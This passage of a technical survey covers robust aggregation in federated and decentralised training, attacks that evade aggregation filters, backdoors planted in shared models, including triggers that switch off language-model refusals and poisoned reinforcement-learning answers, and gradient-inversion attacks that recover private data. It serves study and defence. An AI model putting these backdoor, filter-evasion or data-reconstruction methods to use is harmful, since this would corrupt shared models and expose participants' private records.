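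Xie and colleagues attack the median by having attackers send large values with the wrong sign. With 12 attackers among 25 participants, the median becomes the most extreme honest value on the attackers' side. They prove that the median points the wrong way on average once the true gradient is smaller than 0.29 times the standard deviation of the noise in honest values. Gradients shrink as training succeeds, so they eventually fall below this threshold.

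Against Krum, the attackers all send the same small, reversed copy of the honest average. Suppose that average has length 1, that each honest update differs from it by a length of 1 in a direction of its own, and that 11 of 25 participants send −0.1 times the average. Krum adds up the squared distances to the 12 nearest neighbours, and ten of an attacker's neighbours are identical to it:

attacker's score ≈ 10 × 0 + 2 × (1.1² + 1²) = 4.42

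honest participant's score ≈ 12 × 2 = 24

Krum picks the attackers' update, which moves the model slightly in the wrong direction. Both attacks caused an image classifier's training to fail, but the attackers made up 44% to 48% of the participants, close to the theoretical limit.

Momentum leaves such attackers less noise to hide in, but it does not remove the differences between participants' data.

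### When the unusual participant is honest

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 20 participants and no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different participants held different digits. Plain averaging reached 99% accuracy, while the median reached only 80%. The models trained with the median, the geometric median and Krum had learned just the two or three most common digits. Larger batches do not help, because a participant that holds only sevens computes a gradient for sevens however many examples it uses.

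An accuracy of 80% sounds tolerable only because common digits made up most of the test. In a group of hospitals, patients would lose out at the hospital that differs most from the others, such as a children's hospital among general ones. The server would discard its updates as outliers, and the finished model would work worst for the children. The overall score might hardly change, which is one reason Dang and colleagues recommend reporting how results differ between participants.

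Attackers can make this worse without sending any false values. In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, every attacker copies the updates of one honest participant. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original, so the model learns too much from that participant's data and too little from everyone else's.

The server cannot solve this problem by training longer or collecting more updates. If one participant's updates differ from the rest, it may be an attacker whom the server should ignore, or it may hold valuable data that nobody else has. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any training method there are cases in which

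error ≥ c · (f / n) · G² / μ

The error is the gap in loss between the trained model and the best model for the honest participants. G² is an upper limit on the spread of the honest gradients, μ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, and c is a fixed constant. Doubling the share of attackers doubles this minimum error, and doubling the differences between honest gradients quadruples it. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) analyses a newer method whose guarantee also includes an error that disappears only if participants' data are alike.

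Models large enough to fit all the honest participants' data at once are an exception. Every honest gradient approaches zero near the end of training, so the differences between them vanish and an attacker's gradient stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the best model in this case if attackers are few enough. They consider this condition realistic for modern neural networks. It is less plausible for a language model trained on trillions of tokens, which cannot predict every text perfectly, or for hospitals that label the same symptoms differently.

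### Mixing updates before filtering them

Since the rules work best when honest updates are alike, a server can make the updates more alike before applying a rule. In **bucketing**, the server divides participants at random into small groups, averages the updates within each group, and applies the rule to those averages. Groups of two halve the variance between honest updates, but one attacker spoils its whole group. If 5 of 25 participants (20%) are attackers, they can spoil 5 of 13 groups (38%) when the groups have two members, and 5 of 9, a majority, when they have three.

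Karimireddy and colleagues tested groups of two on the unbalanced digits and on balanced data with 5 mimic attackers among 25 participants. The table gives the accuracy.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
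| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping hardly needed the help, because it shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them.

Allouah and colleagues object that an unlucky draw in bucketing can spread the attackers over many groups. They propose **nearest-neighbour mixing**, which uses no randomness. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. If the honest values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 and an attacker sends −29.3, mixing changes every honest value to 1.075, as in the peer-to-peer example. The median is then exactly the honest average, whereas without mixing it would be 1.0.

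Mixing also strengthens the guarantees. For Krum and both kinds of median, the proven κ stays above 1 even with a single attacker among 100 participants, although the theoretical minimum is about 0.01. With mixing, κ shrinks in proportion to the share of attackers, and the error in training matches the lower bound up to a constant. Like Krum, mixing requires the server to compare every pair of updates.

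But mixing cannot preserve an unusual participant's influence when the attacker sends a value similar to the ordinary ones. If the attacker sends 0.9 instead of −29.3, three of the five mixed values are 0.975, so the median is also 0.975 and the participant with 1.3 loses its influence. Without mixing, the median would have been 1.0, which is closer to the honest average of 1.075.

### The effect of many parameters

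Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates vary independently in each with a standard deviation of 0.001. If attackers send updates that are one standard deviation below the honest average in every parameter, no single parameter looks unusual. But their total deviation is a vector of length 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. The noise in an honest update has about the same length but points in a random direction, so its component in the attackers' direction is only about 0.001. In that direction, the attackers' updates are a thousand standard deviations from the honest average.

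*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) calls a rule strong if its error is at most a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of the honest updates in the direction where they vary most. For weak rules, including the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, this bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters. This is consistent with the guarantees based on κ. Those guarantees don't include the number of parameters explicitly because they measure the spread over all parameters together, which grows as parameters are added.

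Strong rules search for the direction in which the updates differ most. To move the average by δ, attackers who make up a share ε of the participants must lie about δ / ε away from the honest average. This adds a variance of roughly

ε · (δ / ε)² = δ² / ε

in that direction. If 10% of participants want to move the average by 1, they have to be 10 away and add a variance of about 10. The server measures how far each update lies from the average along the most variable direction and removes updates at random, with the farthest most likely to go. Then it looks for the most variable direction among those that remain, and stops when the variance is low enough.

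Finding this direction exactly is impractical for a language model because the usual method needs a table with an entry for every pair of parameters. For 7 billion parameters, at 4 bytes per entry, the table would take up about 200 billion gigabytes. Earlier implementations therefore filtered the parameters in separate blocks of 1,000, which lost the guarantee. HiDRA, an attack designed for such filters, keeps the variance just below the level at which the server would start removing updates.

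Lee and colleagues' method, **RandEigen**, first compresses each update by multiplying it by a table of random numbers. This random projection roughly preserves the distances between updates. With their settings, it shrinks an update of 134 million numbers to about 1,900. The server searches these short versions for suspicious directions until the greatest variance no longer changes between passes, then averages the full updates of the participants that remain. Because the search has no preset threshold, the server needs no clean data to choose one, and attackers have no fixed threshold to stay below.

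In a test with 100 participants, 20 of them using the HiDRA attack, RandEigen kept accuracy on handwritten digits at 93%. Plain averaging and two earlier strong rules fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. With BERT, a language model of about 134 million parameters, and 4 attackers among 20 participants, RandEigen reached 93% accuracy at classifying texts as positive or negative. The others scored between 44% and 47%. RandEigen combined the updates in under 2 seconds per round, while the earlier strong rules took about 37.

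In *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) call RandEigen the state of the art among practical strong rules, because earlier ones cannot achieve their guarantees at the scale of language models. RandEigen's proof covers only cases in which at most 1 in 12 participants is dishonest, although the method worked with up to a third in experiments. Its guarantee is also loose, allowing an error of 116 times the honest participants' standard deviation when 1 in 12 is dishonest. The permitted error even rises as attackers become fewer, which must be a weakness of the proof, since fewer attackers can't do more harm.

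The proof also assumes that removing any fraction 5ε of the honest updates would barely change their average. When 1 in 12 participants is dishonest, that fraction is 42%. The assumption is reasonable if participants hold similar data, but doubtful if one hospital supplies all the examples of a disease. Without any attack, RandEigen reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.5% to 92.5% because it removed some honest updates.

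Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that bias each step only slightly. Huang and colleagues have since shown that such attacks can get past RandEigen. Their method biases the model slightly in a consistent direction, which leaves a detectable mark in the finished model.

### Are such attackers realistic?

In many of these experiments, attackers control a fifth or more of the participants. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that federated learning in real products is safer than they suggest, because attackers control few of the participants. In a system with a million phones, a fifth would be 200,000. An attacker with 1,000 phones would have, on average, one phone in a training round of 1,000 phones. If the server limits the length of each update, that phone can have little effect on the model.

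The argument does not apply to small groups or open runs. One compromised hospital in a group of ten is 10% of the participants. In an open run, the attacker's share depends on how much it costs to register another machine.

If the training software is protected, an attacker who compromises a participant may only be able to change the data the software runs on. Defending against arbitrary messages could then seem excessive. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) compared the two threats mathematically in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*. Their results cover smooth losses on which every flat point is a global minimum, a condition that neural networks do not generally meet.

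When f participants have completely poisoned data but follow the procedure, no method of a broad class based on gradients can guarantee an error below the order of

(f / n) · G² / μ

When f participants may send anything, the trimmed mean with momentum achieves an error of the same order. So for this class of problems, a server that prepares for arbitrary messages gives up at most a constant factor in its worst-case error. The formulas for training time match less well. To come within a distance e of that error, training needs a number of steps of at least the order of

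(1 + f) / n · σ² / (μ · e) + (L / μ) · log(Q₀ / e)

where σ² is the noise in the gradients, L limits how quickly the gradient can change, and Q₀ is the error at the start. The proven time for the trimmed mean has an extra factor of L / μ in the first term, so the two agree only if that ratio is bounded by a constant. Farhadkhani and colleagues suspect that the slower figure is the true one for the whole class of problems.

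They also consider participants who are honest but have some bad examples. If b of the m examples held by each participant are corrupt, the best achievable error is of the order of

(f / n) · G² / μ + (b / m) · σ² / μ

Here σ² measures how much the gradients differ across a single participant's examples. If G² is four times σ², then, ignoring constants, corrupting all the data of 10% of participants does about four times as much damage as corrupting 10% of every participant's data.

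Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study attackers who can change only the labels in their data, for example by marking pictures of cats as dogs. If participants' data differ enough, the plain average has a smaller error than the leading robust rules, both in theory and in experiments. This seems to contradict the result of Farhadkhani and colleagues, but they allow poisoned examples of any kind, which can produce gradients of any size. A wrong label changes a gradient only by a limited amount, so the average already limits the damage, while a robust rule still discards unusual honest updates.

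Equal training errors also do not guarantee equally good models. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) states in its subtitle that Byzantine failures "hurt generalization more than data poisoning", meaning that they do more harm to performance on new examples. An operator may therefore do better by averaging the updates, perhaps with a limit on the length of each one, if it can be sure that every participant runs the right software, which it cannot be if it admits strangers.

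### Scoring updates against trusted data

A server with its own clean examples can cope even with a dishonest majority. In FLTrust, a method published in 2021, the server computes an update g₀ on a small trusted dataset and gives each participant's update xᵢ a score:

scoreᵢ = max(0, cosine of the angle between xᵢ and g₀)

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by their scores. If seven of ten participants send reversed updates, all seven score zero and only the three honest updates affect the average.

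More careful attackers can still do harm. Suppose g₀ has length 1 and the honest updates have a cosine of 0.6 with it. Each attacker can send an update with a component of 0.6 in the direction of g₀ and a component of 0.8 in a harmful direction that all seven attackers share. All ten participants then score 0.6, and the combined update moves 0.6 in the direction of g₀ and 7 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.56 in the harmful one. Scores would also be unreliable for updates like those in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, where even honest participants' updates were almost at right angles to one another.

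A server can instead test whether each update lowers the loss, as the validator in the Covenant run did. In *Bant*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026) combine this kind of test with trust scores. They prove that their methods converge about as well as standard training does without attackers, even if most participants are dishonest. The methods also work with Adam, with several local steps between exchanges, and with only some participants active in a round. The researchers tested them on public datasets and on private heart recordings from medical institutions.

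Any such method depends on the quality of its reference data. If the examples come mainly from adults, an honest children's hospital may score badly, so whoever chooses the examples also decides whose data count. The examples must also stay clean throughout training. An attacker who knows them can design updates that do well on them and badly elsewhere. Even if the examples are secret, they can miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them.

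## Can a participant plant hidden behaviour in the shared model?

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare word or a small patch of pixels. On all other inputs the model works normally, which makes a backdoor harder to notice than sabotage. If an attacker sabotages a model that answers 90% of test questions correctly, the score falls and the operator can return to an earlier checkpoint. If the attacker plants a backdoor that only one question in 100,000 sets off, a test of 10,000 questions will probably contain no trigger, so the score stays at 90%.

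### Replacing the whole model in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that one participant could plant a backdoor in a single round. The server in their image experiment added a hundredth of each participant's update to the shared model. To turn the current model G into a backdoored model X, the attacker therefore sent

100 · (X − G)

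The calculation that lets one participant choose an average also lets them choose the complete model that the averaging produces. It works best late in training, when honest updates are small and largely cancel out.

The backdoored classifier labelled cars with racing stripes as birds. After one attack in one round, it did so almost 100% of the time, and its accuracy on other pictures did not change. Any photograph of a striped car can trigger this backdoor, so nobody has to alter a picture.

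The researchers also attacked a model that predicts the next word, using about 83,000 Reddit users as simulated participants. Eight attackers were enough to make the model complete a chosen sentence with a word they chose half the time, averaged over 100 rounds. Attackers who only poisoned their data and sent ordinary updates had to control far more participants. In the image experiment, they needed 20% of participants to match what 1% could do by enlarging their updates.

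### Limiting and blurring the updates

An update multiplied by 100 is very long, so a server can defend against it by limiting the length of updates. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this defence on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones.

In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. With the limit at 3, the backdoor largely failed even when an attacker took part in every round, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own but helped when the server also added a little random noise to the model. The attack also weakened when fewer than 1% of participants were malicious. However, Sun and colleagues used a small image model and noted that an attacker who planned over several rounds might do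 better.

Limiting the length of updates and adding noise worked less well on text than on images. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a length limit cut the success rate of an image backdoor from 90% to 26%, and a tighter limit with noise cut it to 16%. With Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time under a length limit, and adding noise lowered two of those rates only to 57% and 55%.

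In some systems, participants add noise to their own updates to protect their privacy. This noise can even help an attacker. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers who add the required noise get past the server's filters but plant only a weak backdoor, while those who skip it plant a strong one but are easier to detect.

Their attack, RING, avoids this trade-off because its malicious participants coordinate their noise. If one adds 5 to an entry in its update and another subtracts 5 from the same entry, both updates look noisy, but the noise cancels in the average and the backdoor remains. RING succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences, in tests on three image datasets and one text dataset. It needs at least two malicious participants. Every countermeasure that Li and colleagues tried reduced accuracy or privacy, but they did not consider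 defences applied after training.

### Secret triggers in language models

Developers train most public language models to refuse harmful requests, and a backdoor can switch the refusals off. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a single participant could plant such a backdoor when several sites train a model together. The server rejected updates that made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and it tested whether each participant's model answered harmful questions.

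These checks caught simple attacks. The researchers then trained the attacker's model to keep its ordinary skills and to refuse harmful requests unless a secret trigger was present. This attack succeeded 80% of the time, and the checks detected only 7% of the malicious updates. Tang and colleagues tested it on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

The server's questions could expose the backdoor only if they included the trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible two-token triggers, so trying them all is impractical.

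Comparing participants with one another avoids the need to guess. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that attackers with a shared goal send unusually similar updates, while honest participants' updates vary. It links every pair of updates whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.8. It then describes each participant by its place in the resulting network, such as its number of links, and excludes participants whose description does not fit the majority's.

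Chen and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters. Ten participants, up to four of them malicious, trained each model for 20 rounds. The table gives the results for Llama 2, averaged over five ways of planting a trigger. FLAME and FreqFed are older filters that also group updates by similarity.

| What the attacker wanted | Plain averaging, no trigger | Plain averaging, with trigger | FLAME, with trigger | FreqFed, with trigger | FedGraph, with trigger |
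|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 44% | 47% | 46% | 46% | 7% |
| Negative answers | 1% | 68% | 74% | 72% | 0% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.4% | 61% | 59% | 60% | 7% |
| Wrong labels for film reviews | 45% | 72% | 76% | 68% | 41% |

The older filters hardly helped. FedGraph did much better. According to the paper's summary, it kept attack success consistently below 10%, but one attack still got answers to 21% of harmful requests. The 41% in the last row is less worrying than it looks, because the model mislabelled about as many reviews without a trigger.

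The first row also shows that an attack may not stay hidden. The model trained with plain averaging answered 44% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have revealed the damage.

FedGraph needs an honest majority, and it looks for agreement among attackers, which a lone attacker like the one in *Ghost in the Cloud* would not show. The test covered five attacks but not RING, which makes colluding participants' updates look different from one another. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports another filter that remains effective with many malicious participants and hardly slows training.

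### An attacker in the middle of a pipeline

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant in the middle of a pipeline can plant a backdoor triggered by a word, even though that participant receives activations and never sees the text of a question or an answer. Ersoy and Blagoev work at Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised training.

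Researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on conversations about finance, dividing the model into four stages with one participant each. The attacker controlled the second stage. Because the starting model was public, the attacker could work out a harmful change to that stage in advance on a private copy, then add it to the shared model in small portions during training.

The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger word. The attack did not account for all of this, since training on finance conversations without an attack also produced a model that answered 20% of harmful requests. The attacker added the change gradually, and the loss on finance conversations hardly differed from that of a clean run. When the attacker added the whole change at the start, the loss jumped, which an operator could have noticed. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* warns that checks based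 on training progress may offer no protection against the gradual attack.

In this experiment, the attacker was the only machine running its stage. In the Pluralis tests, which had 16 machines per stage, averaging would have shrunk one machine's change to a sixteenth of its size, although the machine could have kept adding to it. Ersoy and colleagues did not test this setup. They used one small model and left countermeasures for later work. Their attacker also knew which layers it would receive, but an attacker without that knowledge could prepare a change for every possible stage. The main existing defence for pipelines, SENTINEL, may not help, because Dolatabadi and colleagues designed it to catch participants who disrupt training with corrupted signals.

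### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. The work is easy to distribute because participants can generate answers separately and share them as text, which is far smaller than gradients.

Sharing text gives attackers another way to plant hidden behaviour. Medians and limits on vector length work on numbers, so they can't be applied to written solutions. Participants turn the solutions into gradients, but each does so on its own machine, so an honest participant can compute a correct gradient from a poisoned solution.

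In the common method GRPO, a participant compares the answers to one problem with each other. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

and training makes every token in the answer more likely if Aᵢ is positive. The reward usually depends only on the format and the final result. An attacker can therefore write a correct solution, insert an unrelated sentence, and collect the full reward for both.

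Suppose the attacker supplies 3 of the 12 answers to a problem. Early in training, the honest models may get the other nine wrong. The average reward is then 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73. Later, when six of the nine honest answers are right, the advantage falls to 0.58. Attackers therefore have the most influence while the honest models are still weak.

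Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested four attacks on models of 1.5 billion parameters, with one malicious participant out of four. Attack success reached 100% in as few as 50 iterations. They also tested two defences. In the first, which suits participants who all hold the same model, each participant checks whether every token in an incoming answer is among the 50 that its own model ranks as most likely at that point. In the second, a separate language model judges each answer, and answers it rejects earn no reward.

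| Attack | Effect on honest participants' models | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a meaningless phrase | Almost 100% success within 40 iterations | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Write that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Let it succeed until about iteration 50, after which the models unlearned it |
| Load a code library that the attacker controls | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
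| Write needlessly long answers | Answers more than doubled in length | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The token check misses the false sum because "5" may well be a plausible next token under a small model. Neither defence stops long answers, since they are correct and come from the trained model. A limit on length would help, but it has to suit the task.

Anyone who read a few answers would notice the phrase and the false sum, which have no secret trigger. The code library is more dangerous because the attacker could leave it harmless during training and add malicious code once people were using the model.

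Using a judge means losing some good honest solutions. A judge with 14 billion parameters accepted only 3.75% of answers with the phrase and 1.54% of those with the false sum, but it rejected a quarter of the good honest solutions. When it had to decide without first writing out its criticism, it accepted 86% of the answers with the phrase. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the honest solutions but missed the phrase in 37% of the answers containing it. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models concentrate on the mathematics and overlook irrelevant additions. Letting the models in training act as their own judges failed completely, because they learned to accept everything.

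When all participants answered the same problems, the phrase attack failed if the attacker's share was very low. When each participant chose its own problems, a very low share hardly reduced the attack's success, because the attacker supplied every answer to the problems it chose. Withholding the correct results from participants did not help, because the attacker could usually work them out with the model.

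The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though most took longer. None of the attackers tried to get around the defences, for example by adding text that persuades the judge to approve an answer.

### Do backdoors fade?

Later training can overwrite a backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually vanish this way. It also describes replacing the whole model in one round as less realistic in practical systems.

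Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already seen backdoors fade. The one triggered by green cars disappeared sooner than one triggered by striped walls, perhaps because honest participants had pictures that resembled green cars. But even a fairly weak backdoor in the word predictor lasted more than 20 rounds, and an attacker controlling fewer than 1% of the participants could keep renewing a backdoor.

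In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) tried to use this fading, which they call absorption, as a defence. They simulated 100 participants training an image classifier one at a time, with the model's owner choosing at random who went next. Malicious participants added a small patch to some pictures and labelled those pictures falsely. With half the participants malicious, the results after 10,000 steps were as follows.

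| Training | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One trainer, no honest participants to dilute the attack | 99.80% | 79.65% |
| Half the participants honest, no checks | 99.52% | 80.09% |
| Half honest, owner checks 10% of steps | 7.20% | 80.06% |

Fading alone had almost no effect. The checks worked because the owner rejected any false update it found and chose that participant less often afterwards. The checks added less than 3% to the running time. The researchers simulated the checks too, assuming that each would catch a false update 90% of the time.

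The study's formulas suggest how few attackers there must be for fading to work without checks. In the experiment, two malicious steps were enough to plant the backdoor, and it took 28 honest steps in a row to remove it. If p is the share of malicious participants and q = 1 − p, removal takes on average

R = (1 − q²⁸) / (p · q²⁸) steps

and the backdoor is active for a share R / (R + B) of the time, where B, the average wait until it returns, lies between 1/p and 1/p². With 1 malicious participant in 100, the backdoor is active between 0.3% and 25% of the time. With 10, it is active between 64% and 95% of the time. At half, a run of 28 honest steps happens by chance only about once in 268 million tries.

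The defence also depends on the attacker not knowing when training will end. An attacker who knew could poison the last few steps and leave no time for the backdoor to fade, so an open run with a published schedule would lose this protection. The owner must be able to check participants' work too, which is difficult when they train on private data. Seddik and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to systems like Decoupled DiLoCo, but they did not test it on language models or with participants who train at the same time.

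### Repairs after training

Filters used during training can exclude an attacker before a backdoor takes hold, but only if the server is honest and can inspect individual updates. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the attacker is the server, so a filter it ran would be useless. The server uses participants' updates to reconstruct text resembling their data, then plants a backdoor that makes a question-answering model insert advertisements.

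Participants can still weaken a backdoor in the model they receive. In a test with medical questions, it gradually faded as they trained the finished model further on their own clean data. The paper attributes this to the trigger being a topic. Ordinary questions touch on a topic more often than they contain a rare word, so a backdoor triggered by a rare word might last longer.

Ersoy and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from their pipeline model, which a single word triggered, by training the model to refuse harmful requests that did not contain that word. This erased the backdoor if the attacker had added the harmful change all at once, but if the attacker had added it gradually, the model still answered more than 60% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The gradual method made the backdoor harder to remove as well as harder to notice. Longer safety training might have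 removed more of it.

An operator would also find it hard to tell whether a repair had worked. Researchers can measure what remains of a backdoor because they chose the trigger. Without the trigger word, Ersoy and colleagues' model behaved much like one that nobody had attacked, so an operator who did not know the word could get a clean test result while the backdoor still worked.

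## What do shared updates reveal about private data, and can they be hidden?

To filter out poisoned updates, a server has to examine them one by one. A curious operator can search the same updates for private data, because an update can contain the data that produced it. In federated learning, for example, a hospital keeps its records but sends out updates calculated from them.

### How a gradient gives away its input

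Consider a layer of a neural network that multiplies its input x by a table of weights W and adds a list of biases b. Its output number i is

yᵢ = Wᵢ · x + bᵢ

where Wᵢ is row i of the table. Suppose a participant computes the gradient on a single example, and the loss would rise at the rate δᵢ if yᵢ went up. Raising the bias raises yᵢ by the same amount, so the bias gradient is δᵢ. Raising a weight raises yᵢ in proportion to the input number it multiplies, so the gradient for the whole row is δᵢ · x. Anyone who receives both can divide one by the other:

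x = (gradient for Wᵢ) / (gradient for bᵢ)

If the row's gradient is (0.1, −0.2, 0.4) and the bias gradient is 0.5, the input was (0.2, −0.4, 0.8). In the first layer of a network, this input is the participant's data, such as the pixels of a scan or a patient's measurements.

With several examples, the division gives only a blend of their inputs. Suppose a second example has the input (1, 0, 0.5) and a bias gradient of 0.3. The row's gradients add up to (0.4, −0.2, 0.55) and the bias gradients to 0.8, so dividing gives about (0.5, −0.25, 0.69), which matches neither input. Large batches therefore offer some protection. But many networks replace negative outputs with zero, and an example adds nothing to the gradient for an output that it leaves at zero. If only one example in the batch makes an output positive, the division still recovers that example's input exactly.

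A malicious server can bring this about. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the server sends out a model whose first-layer outputs have the same weights but different biases, so each switches on at a different threshold. For example, one might respond to patients over 60 and the next to patients over 61. After some rescaling, the difference between their gradients comes only from patients between those ages. If there is just one such patient, the server can read the whole record. To tell a single record from a blend of several, the server randomly changes the network's last layer between rounds, which changes the proportions of a blend but leaves a single record the same.

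The researchers tested this on income data, with a participant that computed each gradient on 2,048 records. The server recovered every record within 11 rounds and produced no false ones. The best earlier method needed 20 rounds, even when the attacker knew how close together the records lay. After four rounds, about 30% of that method's reconstructions were false, and an attacker could not have told which. The new attack assumes a fully connected network and participants who train whatever model they receive.

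### Reconstructing pictures

Simple division rarely works on deeper networks, but an attacker can guess the input and improve the guess. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method, called gradient matching, in 2019. The attacker starts with random noise x, computes the gradient that x would have produced, and adjusts x to bring that gradient closer to the real one, g:

minimise over x: distance(gradient for x, g) + λ · R(x)

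R(x) penalises pictures that look unnatural, for instance because neighbouring pixels differ too much, and λ sets how much this counts.

Early demonstrations of reconstructing data from gradients used small, simple networks, and later evaluations found the attack much weaker in practice. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that it poses a limited threat to practical systems and that even simple processing of the gradients can stop it. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derived a limit on the attacker's error, part of which grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels, so increasing the batch from one picture to 64 multiplies that part by eight. Trained models also leaked less than untrained ones, and taking several local training steps before sending an update made reconstruction harder.

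The strictest of these tests, in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025), favoured the attacker. Each update came from one picture and a single training step, and the attacker was told the correct label. Of five modern image classifiers, only Swin-T allowed the attacker to reconstruct a partly recognisable picture. With two pictures per update, the reconstruction from Swin-T was also noise.

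Small design choices mattered a good deal. An older network, ResNet18, leaked pictures if it normalised its numbers before each convolution but not if it did so afterwards. Some networks also send running averages of their internal numbers along with the update, usually nine parts old average to one part new batch. The server knows the old average, so it can compute the batch's own:

batch average = 10 · new − 9 · old

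If each new batch has a weight of one tenth in a running average, and that average moves from 0.50 to 0.55, the batch average was 1.0. Knowing the batch average gave the attacker a better target and improved the reconstructions.

These results offer hospitals only limited reassurance. Valadi and colleagues tested one picture per setting and did not consider malicious servers or attackers who have a trained image generator. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution pictures, which resemble the setups that leaked. Guo and colleagues consider attacks by malicious servers impractical because participants can check the model they receive for tampering. Diana and colleagues reply that an attacker using their method can choose realistic-looking weights, which would make the attack harder to notice.

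This uncertainty has already affected a project in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023, Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the weights they exchanged might expose personal data, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues add that Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to such methods if the people running a project assess its risks. The project used tables of patient data, so the recent attack on income records is more relevant to it than the failures with pictures.

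### Reconstructing text

An attacker can verify recovered text more easily than a recovered picture, because each word is either right or wrong. A language model represents each token by an embedding, a list of d numbers. The gradient of an early layer is built from combinations of the embeddings in the batch, so an attacker can test every token in the vocabulary and keep those whose embeddings are consistent with the gradient. *DAGER* (2024) used this test to recover batches of up to 128 texts exactly. The test stops working when the batch contains about d tokens, because d independent embeddings can be combined into any list of d numbers, so every token passes.

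*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) recovered meaningful text, with some wrong words, from longer and more heavily mixed batches. Both methods assume the attacker runs the server and sees one participant's update.

A fellow participant can now do it too. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, use only the old and new shared models, which every participant receives. The difference between them reveals the average gradient G. The attacker then removes its own gradient g from the average of c participants:

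average of the others = (c · G − g) / (c − 1)

An attacker who knows the average gradient can remove its own contribution. If three gradients average 0.4 and the attacker's is 0.2, the other two average 0.5. The attacker then works out which tokens the others used, assembles likely sentences, and checks whether each sentence's gradient is present in what remains. It subtracts the gradients of the sentences it has confirmed, which makes the rest easier to find, and repeats.

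In one test, four other participants each contributed 32 short sentences to an update of a 160-million-parameter model. The batch held 2,048 tokens, well above the model's d of 768. The first pass found 51 of the 128 sentences and later passes found another 49, all of them correct. With texts of up to 96 tokens, the attack found far fewer, and a third of its answers were wrong. The share of text it recovered fell towards zero as more text was averaged into the update. The full attack works only on models with a particular internal layout.

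Following the advice to use several local steps helped with pictures but did not help here, where recovery stayed the same across 20 combinations of step counts and learning rates. Limiting the length of the gradient made no difference either. Adding random noise stopped exact recovery at every noise level tested.

### Adding up values that nobody can read

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server but lets it learn their sum. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it.

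| Participant | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +4 with B, −2 with C | 7 |
| B | 7 | −4 with A, +6 with C | 9 |
| C | 9 | +2 with A, −6 with B | 5 |

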